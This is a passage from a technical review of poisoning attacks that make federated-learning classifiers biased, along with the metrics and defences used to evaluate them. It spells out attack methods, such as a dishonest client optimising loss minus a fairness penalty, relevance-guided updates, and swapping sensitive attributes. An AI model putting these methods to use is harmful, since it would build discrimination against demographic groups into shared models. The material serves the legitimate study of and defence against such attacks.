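$$\bigl|P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)\bigr|$$

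The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people predicted to be in the positive class. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so even a perfect model can have a gap. In the census income data, about 30 percent of men and 11 percent of women have high incomes, so a model that predicted every income correctly would have a parity gap of about 0.19.

Equalized odds compares only people who have the same true class. Write $q_a(y)$ for the fraction of people in group $a$ with true class $y$ who get a positive prediction. Equalized odds requires

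$$q_0(y) = q_1(y)$$

both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$. The condition for $y=1$ is equality of opportunity, which compares recall between the groups. The condition for $y=0$ compares how often the model wrongly gives a positive answer. A model that predicts every income correctly satisfies both conditions despite its parity gap.

By these measures, the attack on the disease class looks like an improvement. It lowers the parity gap from about 0.044 (assuming no false alarms) to zero, because it makes the model give everyone a negative answer. The model satisfies equalized odds before and after the attack.

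### Training a model to be biased

An attacker can also increase these gaps directly. In October 2025, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, described a dishonest client that changes what its model learns to optimise. An ordinary client minimises the training loss $L(w)$, where $w$ stands for the model's parameters. Some methods for fair training add a penalty for unfairness. The attacker subtracts the same penalty:

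$$\min_w \; L(w) - \lambda M(w)$$

Here $M(w)$ is the parity gap or the equalized-odds gap, which the client measures on its own data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. Because of the minus sign, a wider gap improves the model's score.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the attacker is choosing between two models. The fairer model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.37, and the more biased model has a loss of 0.52 and a gap of 0.50. The attacker's score is 0.426 for the fairer model and 0.420 for the biased one, so it picks the biased one. A client that added the penalty would get 0.574 and 0.620 and pick the fairer model. An ordinary client would also pick the fairer model, because its loss is lower. The attacker accepts a slightly higher loss in exchange for a much wider gap, so accuracy can stay almost the same.

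The gap depends on counts of yes-or-no answers, which don't change smoothly with the parameters, so the attacker can't calculate the gap's gradient in the usual way. Instead, the attacker can shift the parameters slightly in both directions and measure how the gap changes.

Kasyap and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients over 50 rounds, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives their results on Adult, the census income data that Rance and Svoboda also used. FairFed and FairTrade are two methods meant to make federated models fairer. The researchers divided the records among the clients at random in one set of tests, and in the other divided them by attributes they don't name so that the clients' data differed.

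| Data and method | Parity gap with 0, 1 and 2 dishonest clients | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 dishonest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Random, FedAvg | 0.371, 0.443, 0.498 | 0.708, 0.724, 0.713 |
| Random, FairFed | 0.368, 0.442, 0.498 | 0.708, 0.723, 0.714 |
| Random, FairTrade | 0.020, 0.049, 0.084 | 0.708, 0.700, 0.697 |
| By attribute, FedAvg | 0.314, 0.591, 0.986 | 0.723, 0.596, 0.503 |
| By attribute, FairFed | 0.324, 0.605, 0.983 | 0.708, 0.644, 0.515 |
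| By attribute, FairTrade | 0.045, 0.067, 0.085 | 0.753, 0.703, 0.578 |

With randomly divided data and plain averaging, two dishonest clients widened the parity gap from 0.371 to 0.498, while accuracy rose from 0.708 to 0.713. One group then received positive predictions about 50 percentage points more often than the other. The attack optimised only the parity gap, but the equalized-odds gap also grew, from 0.298 to 0.430. On four other data sets, two dishonest clients widened the parity gap by 0.036 to 0.093 under plain averaging, while accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

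The steady accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the unattacked model was right only 70.8 percent of the time, less often than a model that predicts a low income for everyone. On three of the other four data sets, it was also less accurate than a model that always gives the more common answer. Kasyap and colleagues may have trained their models to give both classes equal weight, which would explain the low accuracy. But when a model is wrong for 29 percent of people, an attacker has more room to move errors from one group to another without changing the total than they would with a more accurate model.

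Kasyap and colleagues also say that the attack increased bias by up to 90 percent, and *Fairis* (2026), a paper on a defence, repeats the figure. It comes from one data set, KDD, on which the parity gap under FairTrade grew from 0.001 to 0.010. The increase of 0.009 is 90 percent of the gap after the attack. The gap became ten times as large, but the two groups still received positive predictions at rates only one percentage point apart. On Adult, the gap grew by more, from 0.371 to 0.498, but the same method gives an increase of 25.5 percent.

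### One answer for each group

When the data were divided by attribute, two dishonest clients raised the parity gap under FedAvg to 0.986. Since the rate of positive predictions in a group must be between 0 and 1, a gap this large means the model gave a positive answer to at least 98.6 percent of one group and at most 1.4 percent of the other, so it predicted almost entirely one class within each group. The equalized-odds gap was 0.997, so a person's true income made almost no difference to the answer.

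The accuracy of 0.503 fits this pattern. Kasyap and colleagues don't say which trait they measured, but if it was sex, a model that predicted a high income for every man and a low income for every woman would be right about 49.8 percent of the records. These are the high-earning men (20.3 percent) and the low-earning women (29.5 percent). A model that made the opposite predictions would be right about 50.2 percent. The parity gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which of the two happened, though they harm different people. The first model would be right about 89 percent of women and 30 percent of men, and the second about 11 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

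To see the problem, someone would have to count the predictions separately for men and women. Men make up two thirds of the records, so either a third or two thirds of all predictions would be positive, and over the whole test set the model would appear to use both classes.

Accuracy, however, fell 22 points, from 0.723 to 0.503. The attack was therefore easy to notice when it did the most harm, contrary to the general claim that it maintains accuracy. Kasyap and colleagues attribute the fall to strong class imbalance in this test.

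FairFed didn't help in either set of tests. It adjusts each client's weight according to how far the gap on that client's data is from the global gap. When the data are randomly divided, honest clients have similar gaps and weights, so the method hardly differs from plain averaging. Its results were almost the same as FedAvg's even without an attack.

FairTrade applies a fairness constraint while each client trains, then looks for a compromise between fairness and accuracy. It kept the parity gap below 0.09 in every test on Adult, less than a quarter of the gap that FedAvg had on randomly divided data with no attacker. When the data were divided by attribute and two clients were dishonest, FairTrade prevented most of the bias, but the attack still lowered its accuracy from 0.753 to 0.578.

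### Earlier attacks on groups

In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) had already designed an attack that harms one group while keeping overall accuracy high. It works because some parts of a neural network contribute little to its predictions. The dishonest client first trains its model normally, then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the predictions back through the network. At each step, this method divides the credit for a score among the neurons (the network's units) that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contribute 9 and 1 to a score of 10, they receive 90 and 10 percent of the credit. Repeating this layer by layer gives every neuron a relevance score.

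The client calculates these scores for the group it wants to spare. It also estimates which of its examples from that group would make the model worse for the group it wants to harm, and trains the model further on those examples. During this training, a penalty discourages changes to the relevant parts of the network:

$$\gamma \sum_i h_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change to a parameter, $h_i$ is its relevance, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The same change to a parameter with ten times the relevance incurs ten times the penalty, so most of the change goes into parameters that matter little to the spared group.

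Meerza and Liu tested the attack on Adult and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTK Faces, with data unevenly divided among the clients. Each participating client had a 10 percent chance of being dishonest on CelebA and a 20 percent chance on the other two. The table gives the equality-of-opportunity gap, the difference in recall between the groups, before and after the attack.

| Data and trait | Gap, FedAvg | Accuracy, FedAvg | Gap, FairFed | Accuracy, FairFed |
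|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.23 → 0.41 | 91% → 88% | 0.16 → 0.31 | 87% → 84% |
| Adult, race | 0.25 → 0.41 | 83% → 80% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 80% → 78% |
| UTK Faces, race | 0.24 → 0.38 | 87% → 84% | 0.17 → 0.28 | 82% → 76% |

FairFed reduced the gap here, probably because the clients' data differed enough for its weights to matter. But on all three data sets, the FairFed model under attack had a wider gap than the FedAvg model with no attack or protection.

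Kasyap and colleagues ran EAB-FL on Adult as a comparison for their own attack. Under FedAvg, EAB-FL left the parity gap at 0.371, the same as with no attacker, while their own attack raised it to 0.443. Their test used one dishonest client in ten and randomly divided data, which is harder for the attacker than Meerza and Liu's conditions. They also had an interest in showing that their attack was stronger. Together with Meerza and Liu's results, this suggests that the effect of EAB-FL depends heavily on the number of dishonest clients, how the data is divided, or both.

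Two years before EAB-FL, Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *Un-Fair Trojan*, tried to make a model's predictions depend more on race, gender or age without much loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the parity gap between races rose from 0.732 to 0.944, and accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.649. In that attack, the attacker knew the other clients' parameters and could replace the global model. When 10 or 20 percent of the clients instead trained on poisoned data, the gap on COMPAS rose to no more than 0.787, and the gap on the Adult dataset hardly changed.

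*PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a participant who wants to restore the bias that fair training has removed. Fair training can reduce accuracy, so a participant who cares only about accuracy has a motive to do this. In tests on US census data with four combinations of fairness methods, a single attacker widened the parity gap between white and non-white people, and accuracy rose.

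Attackers can also create bias by falsifying the sensitive trait instead of the class label. In an experiment in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a fifth of the clients swapped the value of this trait in all their training records. On COMPAS with uneven data, the equality-of-opportunity gap under FedAvg rose from 0.152 to 0.409, while accuracy fell only from 65.50 to 64.87 percent. With evenly mixed data, the gap rose from 0.118 to 0.193. A defence that looks only for false class labels would miss this attack, because these clients did not change any class labels.

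### Predictive loss or bias

Kasyap and colleagues distinguish their attack from poisoning that targets a single class, which they say causes predictive loss "rather than bias in general". Rance and Svoboda require even accuracy, so they consider a failing class a form of unfairness. Kasyap and colleagues are not entirely consistent about their distinction. They list Rance and Svoboda's attack among earlier attacks on fairness, although the main experiment in Rance and Svoboda's paper harmed classes of pictures rather than groups of people.

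Kasyap and colleagues' description fits some cases better. Suppose an attack makes an income model classify every high earner as a low earner. The model is then right about 89 percent of women and 70 percent of men, because a larger share of men have high incomes. Rance and Svoboda's definition requires equal accuracy for both groups, so by that definition the model is unfair to men. But a high-earning man fares no worse than a high-earning woman, since the model is wrong about both. If a bank that uses the model refuses them loans, they have the same complaint, and it has nothing to do with their sex.

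A disease that mostly affects one ethnic group is a harder case. The model still treats people with the same true class alike, and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are both zero. Yet nearly all the harm falls on one group, even though the model also misses the few patients in the other. An attacker might even choose the disease because of whom it affects. That would be discrimination in the ordinary sense, but neither metric would detect it.

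A gap of zero can also mean that the model has stopped working. In Li and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, attacks on accuracy left FairFed with an accuracy of 50.00 percent and two gaps of 0.000, as one would expect if the model gave everyone the same answer. Li and colleagues therefore accept a fairness score only if accuracy is above a threshold, 60 percent for COMPAS and 80 percent for Adult. This rule excludes a model that has failed completely, but not one that fails only on a rare class. The model that misses every case of the disease is still right about at least 95 percent of people in each group, assuming it raises no false alarms.

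Kasyap and colleagues are therefore right that an attack on a class need not widen the gaps they measure, but they are wrong to treat the resulting errors as separate from bias. Whether such an attack harms a group depends on who belongs to the class and whose cases the model gets wrong. The attack that made a census model miss almost all high-earning women harmed both a class and a group, because it targeted one class within one sex.

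## How the unfairness is measured

A model can miss every case of a disease and still have a demographic parity gap and an equalized odds gap of zero. Measuring an attack on a class therefore requires class-level metrics. All of them come from the confusion matrix, and each omits some information.

### One attack, scored eight ways

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Before the attack, the model classifies 900 images of every class correctly and spreads the 100 errors evenly over the other nine classes. The attack cuts recall for the source class from 0.90 to 0.30. The model now assigns the 600 newly misclassified images to the target class, and its other predictions stay the same.

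- The loss of class recall is a class's recall without the attack minus its recall with it. It is 0.60 for the source class and zero for the others.
- Worst-class recall is the lowest recall of any class.
- The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two sets of classes, such as the source class and all the rest.
- The spread of recall is the standard deviation of the class recalls. After the attack their mean is 0.84. Nine classes lie 0.06 above it and the source class 0.54 below, so the spread is the square root of (9 × 0.06² + 0.54²)/10, or 0.18.
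- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the class recalls, in which a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- The precision of the target class is the fraction of the images assigned to it that really belong there. After the attack this is 900 out of 1,600.
- The attack success rate is 0.61 and not 0.60, because the model already mistook about 11 of the 1,000 source-class images for the target class before the attack.
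- The prediction share of the target class rises to 16 percent, against a true share of 10 percent.

The table adds three other models. The first keeps a recall of 0.90 on two favoured classes, including the target class, and splits all other images evenly between them. The second assigns every image to the target class. The third does the same on data with only two classes, where 99 percent of the images belong to the target class and 1 percent to the source class.

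| Measure | No attack | Source read as target | Two favoured classes | One answer, equal classes | One answer, 99-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Source-class recall (also the worst) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, source class against the rest | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of recall | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
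| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Target precision | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Attack success rate | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target's prediction share (true share) | 10% (10%) | 16% (10%) | 50% (10%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (99%) |

### Averages, gaps and spreads

Worst-class recall is the only one of the summaries that gets worse, or stays at zero, with every failure in the table. It also doesn't depend on how many classes there are. If the same attack hit one class in a hundred, overall and balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points. The spread shrinks too, though more slowly. When one of $K$ equally good classes loses $d$ of its recall, the standard deviation becomes

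$$d\,\frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{K}$$

which is 0.18 for ten classes and 0.06 for a hundred.

The accuracy gap depends on how the classes are divided into two sets. Comparing the source class with all the others gives 0.60 when only that class fails but 0.11 when nine classes fail, because most of the comparison group has failed as well. Rance and Svoboda compare the favoured classes with the rest, which would give 0.90 for the model with two favoured classes. The spread can also fall as more classes fail. It is lower for a model that predicts the same class for every input than for one that still recognises two classes, and it would be zero for a model that failed equally on all ten. It also doesn't show how many classes fail, because five classes at 0.99 accuracy and five at 0.63 have a spread of 0.18 too.

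Balanced accuracy is important, but only when the classes differ in size. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) kept all 5,000 training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class and only a tenth of the pictures from the other classes. The table shows how an untargeted attack by 20 of the 100 clients affected the results.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
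| Equal classes | 70.82% → 42.66% | 70.82% → 42.66% |
| One class ten times as large | 68% → 48% | 52% → 27% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the attacked model looked better on the unequal data than on the equal data. The average class fared much worse. (The figures are approximate. The large class had 64.3 percent recall under attack, which together with a balanced accuracy of 27 percent implies an overall accuracy of about 45, if the test set was as unequal as the training set.)

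### Where the lost images go

Recall shows that the model fails on a class but not which class it predicts instead. Finding that out requires a measure that involves the target class.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, but its definition varies. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, define it as the share of source-class examples that the model assigns to the target class. In *AntiFLipper*, the attackers swap the labels of five pairs of classes, so every class is a source and the rate covers the whole test set. With ten classes of equal size, a rate of 30 percent would mean a loss of at most 3 points of overall accuracy under the first definition and about 30 points under the second.

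A model can misclassify images from the source class even when the attack success rate is low, because that rate counts only the images assigned to the attackers' target class. Jebreel and colleagues saw this when each client held only one class of handwritten digits and the attackers tried to make the model classify 7s as 1s. With the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule, the attack success rate was zero in most cases, but accuracy was poor.

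Target precision matters to anyone who relies on the target label. If an attack sends spam to the newsletters folder, precision is the share of messages in that folder that really are newsletters. But it is a poor way to detect attacks on rare classes. If the source class in the example had 10 images instead of 1,000 and 6 of them were misclassified as the target, target precision would fall only from 0.910 to 0.905.

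The prediction share follows from recall and precision. Write $N_c$ for the number of images that belong to class $c$, $\hat N_c$ for the number the model assigns to it, and $TP_c$ for the images in both sets. Then

$$\frac{\text{prediction share}}{\text{true share}} = \frac{\hat N_c}{N_c} = \frac{TP_c/N_c}{TP_c/\hat N_c} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

This ratio is 1.6 (0.90/0.5625) for the target class and 0.4 (0.30/0.75) for the source class. The ratio is more informative than the difference when classes are unequal in size. On the 99-to-1 data, the common class gets 100 percent of the predictions instead of 99 percent, which looks harmless, but the rare class gets none instead of 1 percent.

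Prediction shares don't reveal a swap between two classes. If a model labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, both shares stay the same, but both recalls are zero. The paired attack in *AntiFLipper* swapped about half of the test digits with plain averaging, evenly mixed digits and 40 percent of the clients dishonest. The model got 49.6 percent of the test digits right and assigned 49.2 percent to the paired class. If the swaps were about equally common in both directions, each digit still received about a tenth of the predictions.

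### Accuracy across honest clients

Client measures show how the errors are distributed across clients, which class measures don't. Two common ones are the variance of accuracy across clients and the accuracy of the worst-off client. Both should include only honest clients, since the attacker isn't entitled to a good model.

A client's loss depends on how common the failing class is in its data, as with the two skin clinics. Suppose ten honest clients with equal amounts of data use the attacked model from the example.

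| Each client's data | Accuracy of worst client | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 84% | 0 points | 0 |
| Half from one class, half spread over all ten | 57% | 9 points | 81 |
| One class only | 30% | 18 points | 324 |

A study that reports only client measures on evenly mixed data could therefore miss the unfairness altogether.

In *FairMean*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) used very uneven data, and two of their ten clients trained on false labels. They tested the CIFAR-10 model on the honest clients' data with correct labels. In the random attack, each false label was a random wrong class. In the paired attack, class 0 was relabelled as 9, class 1 as 8, and so on. The figures below are for plain averaging.

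| Attack | Average accuracy | Variance | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.54% | 40.85 | 54.57% |
| Random | 60.59% | 177.70 | 37.62% |
| Paired | 59.98% | 203.39 | 32.96% |

The variances are in squared percentage points, which makes the change in spread look larger than it is. Under the paired attack the variance grew fivefold, but the standard deviation only a little more than doubled, from 6.4 to 14.3 points. Average accuracy fell by 11.6 points and the worst-off client's accuracy by 21.6, a clear sign that the harm was unequal. But by Zheng and colleagues' definitions, all ten clients are honest without an attack and only eight are honest with one, so the two rows describe different sets of clients, and the worst-off client may not be the same one. A cleaner comparison would use the same eight clients both times.

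Such results are rare. Of the 50 papers on defences that Khan and colleagues surveyed, only 4 percent evaluated performance for individual clients.

### Comparing with a clean run

Unlike real classes, the ten classes in the example start out equally easy. An ordinary model already has an accuracy gap, a spread of recall and a worst class, so these measures mean little until they are compared with their values in a clean run, in which nobody attacks.

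Measuring a single run can be misleading, as Tolpegin and colleagues' results on clothing images show. When no attacker took part in the last round, the model recognised 96.25 percent of trousers and 73.15 percent of shirts. When the attackers relabelled trousers and at least one took part in the last round, recall for trousers fell by about 12 points to 84.32 percent, but trousers were still easier to recognise than shirts. Worst-class recall in those runs would probably have identified shirts, which nobody was attacking.

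An attack can make a model fairer as measured by the standard deviation of recall across classes. If nine classes have a recall of 0.80 and the tenth has 0.95, an attack that lowers the tenth to 0.80 reduces the standard deviation from 0.045 to zero.

The clean run must also use the same division of data among the clients and the same random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the choice of clients. In *AntiFLipper*, plain averaging on very uneven CIFAR-10 data reached 57.6 percent accuracy without an attacker (standard deviation 9.4 points over three seeds) and 43.8 percent when 40 percent of the clients were dishonest (standard deviation 9.1). With this much variation, an attacked run on a favorable division of the data could easily score higher than a clean run on a less favorable one. *AntiFLipper* used the same divisions and the same sets of attackers for every method, so it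 could compare the methods seed by seed.

Researchers also have to decide whether the dishonest clients train honestly in the clean run or are left out of it. The choice matters when those clients hold most of a rare class. Suppose one hospital has 60 percent of the cases of a disease. If it trains honestly in the clean run, the measured loss of recall includes the damage from its false labels and what the other hospitals lose by no longer having its correct ones. If it is left out, the loss covers only the damage from the false labels. Either choice is reasonable, but losses measured in different ways can't be compared directly.

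### How many test examples a class needs

Recall is an estimate from a limited number of test examples. If the model's true recall is $r$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples of the class, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured recall of 0.90 is about 0.01 with 1,000 examples and 0.04 with 50. A common rule of thumb is that chance can explain a difference of up to two standard errors in either direction, so a measured recall of 0.90 on 50 examples is compatible with a true recall from about 0.82 to 0.98.

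Sampling error in per-class accuracy is a serious problem for rare classes, where overall accuracy is also least informative. If accuracy on a class is about 90 percent, getting the standard error down to 0.01 takes 900 examples of that class. If the class makes up 0.5 percent of the data, a randomly sampled test set would need about 180,000 examples.

Testing the clean and attacked models on the same images helps, because only the images whose results differ carry information about the attack. But a very small sample can still be inconclusive. Suppose that, out of 50 test images of one class, the attacked model misclassifies 6 that the clean model got right and correctly classifies 1 that the clean model got wrong. Recall has fallen by 10 points. If each of the 7 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still happen one time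 in eight.

Small test samples also tend to make worst-class recall look lower than it is, because the lowest score usually comes from a class that chance has pushed down. If every class has a true recall of 0.90 and 50 test examples, the lowest measured recall will average about 0.83 with ten classes and about 0.78 with a hundred. Small samples also inflate the variance across clients. Khan and colleagues set aside a twelfth of each client's CIFAR-10 data for testing, or about 50 pictures for an average client. At 70 percent accuracy, chance alone adds about 42 squared percentage points to the variance, slightly more than the total variance that Zheng and colleagues measured across their much larger clients without an attack.

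Recall varies between training runs, and adding test examples doesn't remove that variation. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments with 10 percent dishonest clients, the target class's recall had a standard deviation of up to 1.13 points over ten runs. The average of ten runs has a standard error of up to 0.36 points, so the 3-point gain for cats is probably real, while the 0.25-point gain for dresses could be chance.

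### Missing classes and best rounds

Some studies report a "main-task" accuracy that leaves out the source class. In the example, it would be 0.90 both before and after the attack. This is a valid check on whether the other classes suffered, but it isn't the accuracy that users of the model experience. The two differed by about 10 points for Sun and colleagues' digits.

Reporting the best round, as Sun and colleagues do, can distort results just as much. Shejwalkar and colleagues define an attack's impact as the highest accuracy reached in any round without the attack minus the highest reached with it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) uses the same definition and takes the median over five seeds, in CIFAR-10 experiments of 2,000 rounds.

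Reporting the maximum over all rounds overstates the attack success rate and understates the loss of accuracy. Suppose a malicious client takes part in one round in ten. In that round the model misclassifies 60 percent of the source class as the target class, and in the other nine it recovers and misclassifies 1 percent. The best-round success rate is 60 percent, although the average is 7 percent. The best-round accuracy comes from one of the nine good rounds and shows no damage. A paper that reported both numbers would describe a highly successful attack with no loss of accuracy, although the two results never occurred in the same round.

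The highest accuracy across rounds can be a reasonable measure of untargeted attacks. A server that tests the model after every round can keep the best version, so the maximum is close to the accuracy of the model it would deploy. This assumes that the server has a good test set and selects the model by a measure that would reveal the failing class. A server that stops after a fixed number of rounds gets the last round's model, even if an earlier one was more accurate.

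Jebreel and colleagues and *AntiFLipper* instead average over the last ten rounds, which is a better default. Jebreel and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of source-class recall over training. With evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data and plain averaging, this coefficient rose from 0.13 without attackers to 0.26 when 40 percent of clients were dishonest.

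This measure needs careful interpretation when recall is near zero. In the digit experiment with one class per client, it was 14.14 for the multi-Krum rule with 20 percent dishonest clients. This is the highest value the measure can take, the square root of the 200 rounds, and it occurs only if the model recognised the source class in just one round. With 30 percent or more dishonest clients, recall was zero in every round, so the formula divides by zero and the table leaves these worst results blank.

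### Divergence between models

*Biasing Federated Learning with A New Adversarial Graph Attention Network* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest client listens in on honest clients' updates and uses a neural network to generate a similar update that biases the global model. The abstract reports a 60.9 percent increase in a different measure of unfairness.

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

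$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence between $P$, which comes from a client's model, and $Q$, which comes from the global model, is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The attacker tries to maximize the smallest divergence among the clients.

This calculation uses no labels or predictions. Li and colleagues apply the formula to the model's parameters, but they don't explain how they turn a model into a probability distribution. If the formula compares how often different parameter values occur, the divergence has little to do with errors. For example, doubling every parameter of a linear classifier without bias terms doubles all the scores and changes no predictions, yet the divergence rises from zero to about 0.32 if the parameters are normally distributed. Swapping the output weights of two classes keeps the divergence at zero because the set of parameter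 values is unchanged, but the model now mistakes each class for the other.

The smallest divergence doesn't measure inequality between clients, even if each client's divergence measures how well the global model suits it. If two clients have divergences of 1 and 5 and an attack raises the first to 4, the minimum quadruples even though the clients have become more alike. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues themselves describe fairness as an equitable distribution of performance across users, which is much closer to what Zheng and colleagues measure.

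According to the detailed results, the 60.9 percent is the increase in average divergence over a rival attack, not over a clean run. That figure is for pictures of house numbers with five attackers; on CIFAR-10 it was 70.2 percent. Li and colleagues also report Jain's index, which equals 1 when all values are the same and falls as they become unequal, but they calculate it from the updates, not from accuracy. Even if it were calculated from accuracy, it wouldn't be very sensitive, since for the class recalls in the example it falls only from 1 to 0.96.

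The study reports that the clients' local models remained as accurate as before. However, each client had trained its local model on its own data again, which could repair damage that the global model still has. The classes were equal in size, and the paper gives no accuracy for any single class, so the experiments neither show nor rule out that the errors became unequal. The introduction suggests a test that would have settled this. An attacker whose vans are all red might teach the model that vans are always red, and comparing recall for vans of other colours with and without the attack would show whether it did.

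### When the server has no test data

All the class measures so far need labelled test examples, which a server in federated learning often lacks. It can ask the clients. In *AntiFLipper*, each client runs the global model on its own data and reports, for every class, how many examples it has and how many the model gets right. With ten classes the report takes up 84 bytes. If client $i$ has $n_{ik}$ examples of class $k$ and the model gets $c_{ik}$ of them right, the server's estimate of recall is

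$$\hat r_k = \frac{\sum_i c_{ik}}{\sum_i n_{ik}}$$

*AntiFLipper* also weights each client by how far the server trusts it, which doesn't change the basic idea.

The estimate depends on what dishonest clients report. Suppose the clients together hold 1,000 examples of each class, dishonest clients hold 600 of the 1,000 source-class examples, and the attack has lowered recall for that class to 0.30 everywhere.

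- If the dishonest clients report results for the true labels, the estimate is 0.30, which is correct. *AntiFLipper* calls this faking, because it hides who the attackers are, but it doesn't hide the damage.
- If they report results for their false labels, their 600 images count as members of the target class. The source-class estimate comes from the honest clients' 400 images and is still correct. The estimate for the target class goes wrong, and it rises from 0.57 to 0.79 as the attack takes effect, because the model increasingly agrees with the false labels.
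- If they invent their numbers and claim that the model gets 540 of the 600 right, the estimate is 0.66, and more than half of the damage disappears.

*AntiFLipper* tests the first two kinds of report but not invented numbers, which are easy to make up and which the server can't check. The method also fails for a class that only dishonest clients hold. If those clients report under their false labels, the class has no examples left and drops out of the calculation.

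Even when clients report honestly, they count results on data they have trained on, so recall will usually look better than it would on new cases. Setting some examples aside for testing avoids this, but the samples are small. The counts also reveal each client's mix of classes, such as how many cancer patients a clinic has. *AntiFLipper* suggests a cryptographic protocol that would show the server only the sums, but doesn't implement it. A server that saw only sums would also be even less likely to detect an invented report.

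Alternatively, the server can collect a small clean test set. The FLTrust defence, which uses such a set for training, had 100 examples in the *AntiFLipper* experiments, ten for each class. With ten examples, a fall in a class's recall from 0.90 to 0.30 would be noticeable, since the model would get about 3 right instead of 9, but a fall to 0.80 would not. A random sample of 100 examples from the population would have a 61 percent chance of containing no members of a class that makes up 0.5 percent of it.

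A clean test set can also leave out the examples that the poisoning affects. Perifanis and Pavlidis, for instance, tested mostly ordinary circles and may have missed much of what the model learned from false labels on unusual ones. The same could happen if a hospital's server tested a model only on images from one type of camera.

The server can estimate prediction shares without labels, from any representative set of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs should be circles and the model labels only 4 percent as circles, something is wrong. On balanced data at least, this check immediately catches a model that predicts only one class. It misses swaps and cannot distinguish an attack from a real change in the population.

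The clean set and the client reports have different weaknesses, so it helps to combine them. The clean set gives the server figures for common classes that clients cannot falsify. The reports also cover rare classes. If the two disagree widely on a common class, this suggests that a client is reporting false figures.

### What a study should report

The confusion matrix contains every class measure in the table above, so printing it lets readers calculate whichever they prefer. A study of an attack on a class should report at least:

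1. the confusion matrix of the attacked model and of a clean run with the same division of data and seeds or, if there are too many classes to print, the recall, prediction share and number of test examples of each class
2. the source class's loss of recall, with its standard error, and the worst-class recall in both runs
3. the attack success rate in both runs, since ordinary mistakes count towards it
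4. overall accuracy with the source class included, and balanced accuracy if the classes are unequal
5. the average and worst accuracy and the variance across the same honest clients in both runs, with the number of test examples per client
6. the share of source-class examples that carried a false label, as well as the number of dishonest clients
7. the number of seeds, the variation between them, and which rounds the figures come from, preferably the average of the last ten

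## What defences prevent, and what they cost rare classes

Most defences against poisoning change how the server combines updates. They discard or limit updates that differ from the rest. They assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates, which is reasonable when every client has a similar mix of data. When the mix varies between clients, the one with the most unusual update may be the only honest client that holds a rare class.

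### Krum and the trimmed mean

In the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values it receives for each parameter, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. A related rule, the coordinate-wise median, keeps only the middle value.

Krum compares whole models. If there are $n$ clients and the server expects at most $f$ of them to be dishonest, client $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

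where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ models closest to client $i$'s model $w_i$. The model with the lowest score becomes the next global model. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring models instead.

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each send a value for one parameter. Of the nine honest clients, two send 2.4, four send 2.5, two send 2.6, and the ninth, which holds a rare class, sends 4.5. The tenth client is an attacker and sends −11.6. The honest clients average 2.72, but including the attacker lowers the average to 1.29. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 2.5, because it removes the rare-class client's value along with the attacker's. Krum, which selects the value with the lowest score, also excludes both. With $f=1$, the first eight clients score at most 0.12, the ninth about 28 and the attacker about 1,389.

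### Results against the attack on fairness

Rance and Svoboda tested both rules against their own attack, which keeps a few favoured classes accurate while the rest fail. They also tested weak differential privacy, which limits the size of updates and adds a little noise. The table gives accuracy in percent and the growth of the accuracy gap in points.

| Task and defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Growth of gap |
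|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.70 | 17.90 | 85.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 91.59 | 63.78 | 6.26 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 91.98 | 63.11 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10, weak differential privacy | 93.60 | 17.62 | 85.29 |
| Census, none | 84.81 | 81.57 | 53.44 |
| Census, Krum | 84.82 | 84.64 | −1.72 |
| Census, trimmed mean | 84.83 | 84.76 | 1.82 |
| Census, weak differential privacy | 75.66 | 76.38 | 2.23 |

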